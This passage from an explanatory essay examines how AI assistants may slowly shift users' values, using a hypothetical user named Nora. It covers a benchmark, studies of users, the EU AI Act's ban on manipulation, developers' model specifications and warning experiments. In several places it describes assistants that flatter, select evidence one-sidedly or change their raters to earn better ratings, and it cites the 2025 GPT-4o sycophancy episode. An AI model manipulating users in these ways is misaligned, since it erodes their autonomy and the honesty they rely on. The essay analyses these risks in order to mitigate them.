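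Human annotators then score the user's view after each session on several scales from −1 to +1. They have a log of the facts that came up, so they can separate changes that follow evidence from changes that don't. One of the benchmark's four measures, belief revision accuracy, tests how well a model keeps up when evidence changes the user's mind. For a single session it is roughly

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the model's estimate and her new view) / (distance she moved).

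Suppose Nora's support for putting work first goes from −0.4 to +0.4 after she sees the pay data. A model that estimates her new view at +0.2 is off by 0.2. Her view moved by 0.8, so the model scores 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. A model that assumes she still holds her January view of −0.4 scores 0.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models that personalised heavily were bad at resisting drift, and models that stuck closely to facts tended to miss legitimate changes of mind. An assistant for Nora could fail in either way, by encouraging each passing mood or by continuing to remind her in December of priorities she had given up for good reasons.

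The benchmark can't show how often either failure changes a person, because it includes no real users. Annotators wrote 40% of the conversations and another language model generated the rest. The simulated Nora moves from −0.4 to +0.4 because her part was written that way. A real user might ignore the evidence, or change her mind three weeks later after talking to her sister. A bad score shows that a model has a tendency that might influence people, which is useful for a developer to know before release. Measuring the influence itself requires studying people.

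The log of evidence has another weakness with real conversations. If Nora's assistant gave her 50 true facts that all favoured work, an annotator could record 50 revisions and no drift. The annotator could catch this only if the log also included relevant facts that the assistant left out.

### A trial that would fit Nora

The studies of real users meet different conditions, and their gaps don't fall in the same places.

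| Study | Random assignment | Baseline | Persistence | Spread | User's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalla | Yes | Unmodified chatbot | Eight weeks of use | One economic policy | Not among the main results |
| Teng and colleagues | Yes, of conversations | Neutral conversations | Two weeks | Little, even to punishment | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Of personalisation, not of use | Chatbot without personal information | Five days of use | Willingness to ask people for advice | Partly, on regret about what they disclosed |
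| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | One day without AI | Two weeks after the break | Loneliness and contact with people | Partly, in their own comments |
| Sharma and colleagues | No | None | Single conversations | Not measured | Only when users voiced regret |

A trial for someone like Nora would have to last about a year and measure priorities that people discuss with an assistant most days. It should recruit new users, because existing users may already have changed. Before participants started using the assistant, researchers would ask them what they would give up for an evening with friends, and how they would judge a few cases unrelated to their own lives, such as a brother who leaves a job to nurse a friend. The researchers would repeat these questions during the year and three months after it ended. Finally, they would show each participant her old answers and the pattern in the assistant's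 replies to her, and ask which of her changes she wanted to keep.

For a year-long study, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations with a simple comparison. If only 37% stayed for the year, as in the Character.AI survey, they would have to start with about 8,500 people in total. A university would struggle to pay for that, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could easily recruit that many.

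Researchers would struggle to justify giving people an assistant designed to draw them away from their friends just to see whether it worked. But if a developer found that its existing assistant responded more warmly to users' promotions than to their birthday parties, the developer could correct the tone for a randomly chosen half of volunteers first and for the other half a year later.

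## Rules and designs that limit an assistant's influence

A developer that found its assistant was changing users would still have to decide which changes to prevent. European Union law partly determines this, because Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025.

### What the EU bans

A system breaks the ban only if it meets all four main conditions. It must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that objective, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must therefore make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made. The result must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission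 interprets each condition, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

The Commission reads the first condition broadly. Subliminal techniques include images that flash by too fast to notice, but also influence that affects a person's values and opinions without her realising it. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or weaknesses, and they count even if nobody intended them. The Commission mentions that a system may learn them because manipulation can "game" training on human feedback. *Recital 29*, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, adds techniques that people notice but can't resist, so the Act's view of manipulation matches that of the philosophers who think it can happen in the open. But the Commission exempts "merely incidental" manipulation, as long as the developer took suitable precautions against any significant harm that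 was reasonably likely.

The Commission says that to make an informed decision, a person needs to know her options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may be affecting her behaviour. Few users of any assistant know how it may be affecting them. The Commission also borrows from consumer law the principle that presenting accurate information in a distorting way can mislead people. Giving a user fifty true facts that all favour work could therefore count against an assistant.

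The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission would weigh its severity, the number of people affected and their vulnerability, and whether the harm builds up or can be undone. One of its examples of a banned system is a well-being chatbot that pushes some users to exercise without rest or water until they fall seriously ill, even if the developer never intended this. A chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking would be outside the ban, because the health benefit outweighs some temporary discomfort. Both chatbots bypass the user's judgment, but only the first causes serious harm. In practice, the Act combines a test of the route by which a system changes someone with a test of the resulting harm, and a change that fails only the route test is legal under this article.

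| Condition | Does the ratings version of Nora's year meet it? |
|---|---|
| Technique | Arguably. The extra warmth about work was systematic, but the developer could call it incidental |
| Distorted behaviour | Probably. She sees her friends much less |
| Impaired decision | Doubtful. She knew what she was giving up each Thursday, but not how the assistant was affecting her |
| Significant harm | Probably not, unless losing her friends damages her health |

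Slow change is hardest to fit under the third condition. Recital 29 covers harms that accumulate over time, so a regulator could add up a year of small harms, but would still need a decision that Nora wouldn't otherwise have made. Suppose she skips a friend's wedding in November to finish a project, when in January she would have gone. She knew about both and chose what she valued more by then. Whether the assistant impaired that decision depends on whether her ability to decide includes the values she decides with. The Commission counts distortion of "opinion- and belief-formation" as a possible impairment, which gives a regulator some room to find impairment here, but it doesn't say that a change of values is enough.

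Legislators have since amended Article 5 but left its wording on manipulation unchanged. The official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. EU consumer law does not require significant harm, but it protects only the decisions people make as customers. It might help Nora if the assistant had manipulated her into renewing her subscription, but not if it had only made her a worse friend.

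### A ban on distorting preferences

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, identified a gap of this kind while the Act was still a draft. A system could distort someone's preferences at one time, T1, and the harmful behaviour might follow only much later, at T2. If the law covered only distorted behaviour, there would be none to find at T1, and by T2 the person would simply be doing what she wanted. They proposed that the Act also expressly prohibit systems that "purposefully and materially manipulate or distort" the preferences of a person or group.

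The final Act still refers only to behaviour. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban doesn't depend on when the harm appears, as long as it is reasonably likely. This helps with a system that fosters an addiction, but not when the new preference never leads to anything that legally counts as harm.

One objection is that the proposal would cover ordinary advice, because Franklin and colleagues define a preference as any mental process, conscious or not, that produces a sense of liking or disliking something. By that definition, a music app changes preferences every time someone uses it to discover a band. But nearly all advice changes behaviour, which the existing ban already covers, and nobody takes the Act to outlaw advice. The ban's wording about technique limits its scope, and could limit the proposal in the same way.

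The objection that the ban would be vague is harder to answer. A decision happens at a particular time, so a court can ask what the person would have done otherwise, but a preference may have no clear starting point. To call a preference distorted, a court would need some idea of what the person would have liked without interference, and it would face all the difficulties of choosing a baseline. Developers who couldn't predict how courts would rule might make their assistants avoid saying anything that could change a user's mind.

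The placement of the new words also matters. If the legislators added "or preferences" after "behaviour" and kept the rest of the article, a change would still have to cause significant harm, and Nora's probably wouldn't. If they wrote a separate ban with no harm condition, it would cover the chatbot that uses subliminal means to help smokers quit. Some people would welcome that, but it would do much more than close a loophole.

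Even a separate ban might not cover the ratings version. Franklin and colleagues take "purposefully" to mean that a system has an incentive to change someone and acts as if it were pursuing that incentive. User tampering fits this definition, but Nora's assistant might not, because it would have earned the same ratings whether or not she changed.

### What developers tell their models

Developers write their own rules for how their models should treat users, and use these rules in training. The rules can cover conduct that causes no legal harm, and they rely on different tests.

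| Text | What it asks of the model | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Not to distort decisions by manipulation in a significantly harmful way | Route and harm together |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 | To follow people's intentions and strengthen their ability to choose for themselves | Route, with the user's present wishes as the guide |
| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | Not to bypass people's reason, influence them in ways it wouldn't disclose, or foster reliance they wouldn't endorse | Route, disclosure and endorsement |
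| Microsoft's draft code, September 2026 | To put human control above capability and finishing the task | Human control, which is none of the four |

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganised its rules around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company takes this to mean strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and has added default behaviours to support it. The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), also told a model not to steer users towards the model's own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation or selective emphasis. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

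OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and a new passage explains how models should use past conversations and memories to work out what people want. For most requests, users would want this. But by December, Nora's assistant would be faithful to a preference for work even though it had helped create her preference. The value of human agency could count against following that preference if the model judged that a year of lopsided praise had weakened her ability to choose. To decide that, the model would have to look at the whole year, even though the request is only to plan a Thursday.

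Anthropic's constitution comes closest to the tests philosophers have proposed. It tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and to appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. It also allows people to rely on Claude if, on reflection, they would endorse doing so, and suggests that Claude help those who rely on it for emotional support find other support too. An assistant that followed this suggestion might have asked Nora in March when she had last seen her friends.

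The disclosure test works well against a deliberate scheme but less well against a bias that training has spread thinly over thousands of replies, because any adviser would happily admit to each individual compliment. The endorsement test is hard to apply to Nora because by December she endorses her reliance. The constitution doesn't settle whether the test should use her judgment from before she came to rely on the assistant or her judgment in December, and perhaps a document meant to guide everyday conversations couldn't.

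Microsoft's draft, as THE Journal reported in September 2026, requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revision should guide development from 2027. The priority it gives to control protects people against a model that disobeys them, but Nora's assistant never disobeyed her. She could have shut it off at any time that year and had no reason to.

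All these texts describe what a developer wants, which may differ from what its training produces. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version of its Spec that its production models did not yet fully follow it. Its rules already warned against sycophancy when it released a GPT-4o update that flattered people in April 2025. OpenAI's process also rewarded the model for being liked, and for a few days that reward influenced the model's behavior more than the rule did.

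### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Disclosure is the measure with the best experimental evidence. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. In the week before the requirement took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested whether knowing this makes any difference.

In one experiment, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot instructed to persuade them with facts and to hide that aim. One group saw no notice. A second group saw a prominent label before the chat, and a banner throughout, saying that the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose. All participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and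 after the chat.

| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| Label saying it was AI | 13.1 points |
| Label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label had no measurable effect, and the researchers could rule out one larger than 3.7 points in either direction. This is probably because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of every group, including the one with no label, said so afterwards. The instructions gave people new information and halved the chatbot's effect. People who saw them argued back more and thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot, though they were hardly angrier.

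A regulator can require such a notice only where someone has written instructions for the assistant to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning that would fit any chatbot. It told people that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present only one side of an issue. In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some of them also learned which way the chatbot would argue.

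Across both experiments, warnings cut the change in people's views by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The general warning alone cut it by 46%. The absolute effects were modest, at 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and a little over 3 in the second, because the chatbots hadn't changed people's views much to begin with. Adding the chatbot's actual aim to the warning made no significant difference, but the second experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. People's general trust in AI didn't fall significantly.

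These results are encouraging for anyone worried about one-sided advice, which is what the warning described. But every chatbot in both studies was trying to persuade, so neither study tested whether a warning also makes people discount an assistant that summarises the evidence fairly. Orchinik and Rand say that future work should look for ways to make people more discerning rather than just more sceptical. In the evidence version of Nora's year, she would have been worse off if a warning had led her to ignore half of what the pay data showed.

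Both studies also tested a single conversation, and the researchers who ran the experiment in Britain caution that the effect may weaken as people get used to the warning. Suppose a warning halved the weekly shift in the ratings version from 0.08 points to 0.04, but only for the first ten weeks, after which Nora stopped reading it. She would move 0.4 points in those weeks and 3.2 in the other forty. Work would lead by 1.6 points in December, compared with 2 without a warning. If the warning had kept working all year, her ratings would have ended in a tie.

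Disclosing intent would have helped her even less, because there was none. If the company had shown her the assistant's full instructions, she would have found nothing about her friends. She needed a measurement showing that this assistant responds more warmly to promotions than to parties.

### Reviews, limits and slower ratings

Other measures have less evidence behind them, so their merits have to be judged mostly from how they would work.

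An assistant could hold a periodic review, in which it shows a user every few months what she once said about her priorities and asks whether she still agrees. This would catch drift that is too slow to notice in any single week. Each review has to compare her current views with those she held at the start. At 0.08 points a week, Nora moves about 1 point a quarter. If each review compared her only with the previous quarter, she would see four small changes over the year and could miss that they add up to about 4 points since January.

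A review would miss whatever nobody thought to ask about in January. It also couldn't show whether a change came from her friends having babies or from the assistant's praise. Someone would have to choose which of her old remarks to show, and if the assistant picked those from a January evening when she was tired and sounded unserious, the review would push her further towards work. Her own written answers to fixed questions would be safer than a summary, but when she reads them in December, she may feel only that she has grown up.

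Users could also set limits themselves. Nora might tell the assistant to give her the case against any big change, to keep two evenings a week free, or not to comment on her ambition. The closest evidence is the experiment with phone limits, which suggests that many people would use a well-designed tool like this and moderately change their behaviour.

Limits of this sort work well for influence that a person can foresee and describe, such as changes to habits. They work poorly in the ratings version, because Nora would have had to guess in January that tone was the danger. A numerical cap on how far the assistant may move her avoids the guessing, but someone must then measure the movement. Most people will also never set a limit, and the people who trust their assistant the most may have the greatest need for one.

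The developer could instead train the assistant on ratings that people give its advice some months later. *Long-term Measurements* argues for this general kind of training. Suppose Nora has missed a friend's birthday dinner, and the assistant could answer her in three ways. The ratings below are invented and run from 1 to 5.

| Reply | Her rating at once | Her rating three months later | The later result, judged by what she wanted in January |
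|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her a good friend will understand | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Tells her to ring and apologise | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Persuades her that such dinners don't matter | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Training on immediate ratings favours the first reply. Delayed ratings avoid that mistake, because by then the friend has stopped calling, but they favour the third reply, which leaves her with nothing to regret. A longer delay also increases what the system can gain by changing the person who does the rating. Judging the result by her January wishes favours the second reply, but it also penalises every assistant that helped someone outgrow what she wanted in January.

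Delayed ratings also have practical problems. After three months, Nora has had hundreds of replies and can't tell which ones led her to lose a friend. People who were badly served may have left, so they never give a rating. A developer might do better to use delayed ratings to check a finished model than to reward it during training. The developer could still hold back a release that people came to regret, and the model would be under less pressure to change people so that they have no regrets. But if the developer repeats the check over many releases, it will still select for whatever models pass it.

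### Whether limits treat people as children

Any limit on an assistant's influence can seem insulting to the user. An adult who asks for the best arguments against her own way of life is entitled to hear them, and an assistant that withheld some because she had already changed enough this month would be deciding what she may think. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives human autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons for having the company's models follow a set order of instructions, even when some people would disagree with the result. Someone could use the same reasons to argue against a limit on how far a conversation may change its user.

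Limits on an assistant's influence can also keep people in bad situations. A man who grew up in a sect may ask an assistant whether his leader's prophecies came true. An honest answer could change most of what he values within weeks. A cap on influence would interrupt that change halfway, and a review that kept reminding him of his earlier beliefs might lead him back to them. He had fewer facts and less freedom when he held those beliefs, so it is odd to protect him by holding him to them.

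These objections are convincing against limits on how far a person may change, but much weaker against limits on how an assistant may influence them. If the assistant may not flatter the man, hide relevant facts or choose evidence without regard to the truth, he can still leave the sect, and for reasons he has checked. The rule restricts the company rather than him. Similarly, a law that stops surveyors from taking secret commissions from sellers limits how surveyors may influence house buyers, but it doesn't treat the buyers as children.

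A person can also waive many of these limits if she knows what she is agreeing to. In one of the Commission's examples, a language-learning system uses subliminal techniques on people who know about them and have freely chosen to learn that way, and the Commission doesn't consider it manipulative. Likewise, there would be little to object to if Nora had asked in January, before any cheering began, for an assistant that cheers her on at work and says little about her evenings. A child can't give permission on the same terms, and a parent who gives it for him is deciding how someone else will change.

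Most users probably never choose, so the developer has to pick a default for them. Equal warmth towards promotions and birthday parties seems fair, because people who disagree about the importance of work and friendship could both accept it. But few people would want equal warmth towards a birthday party and a fifth night of gambling. In such cases the developer has to judge what is good for the user. The most it can do is publish that judgment and let her overrule it at a time when she isn't about to gamble.
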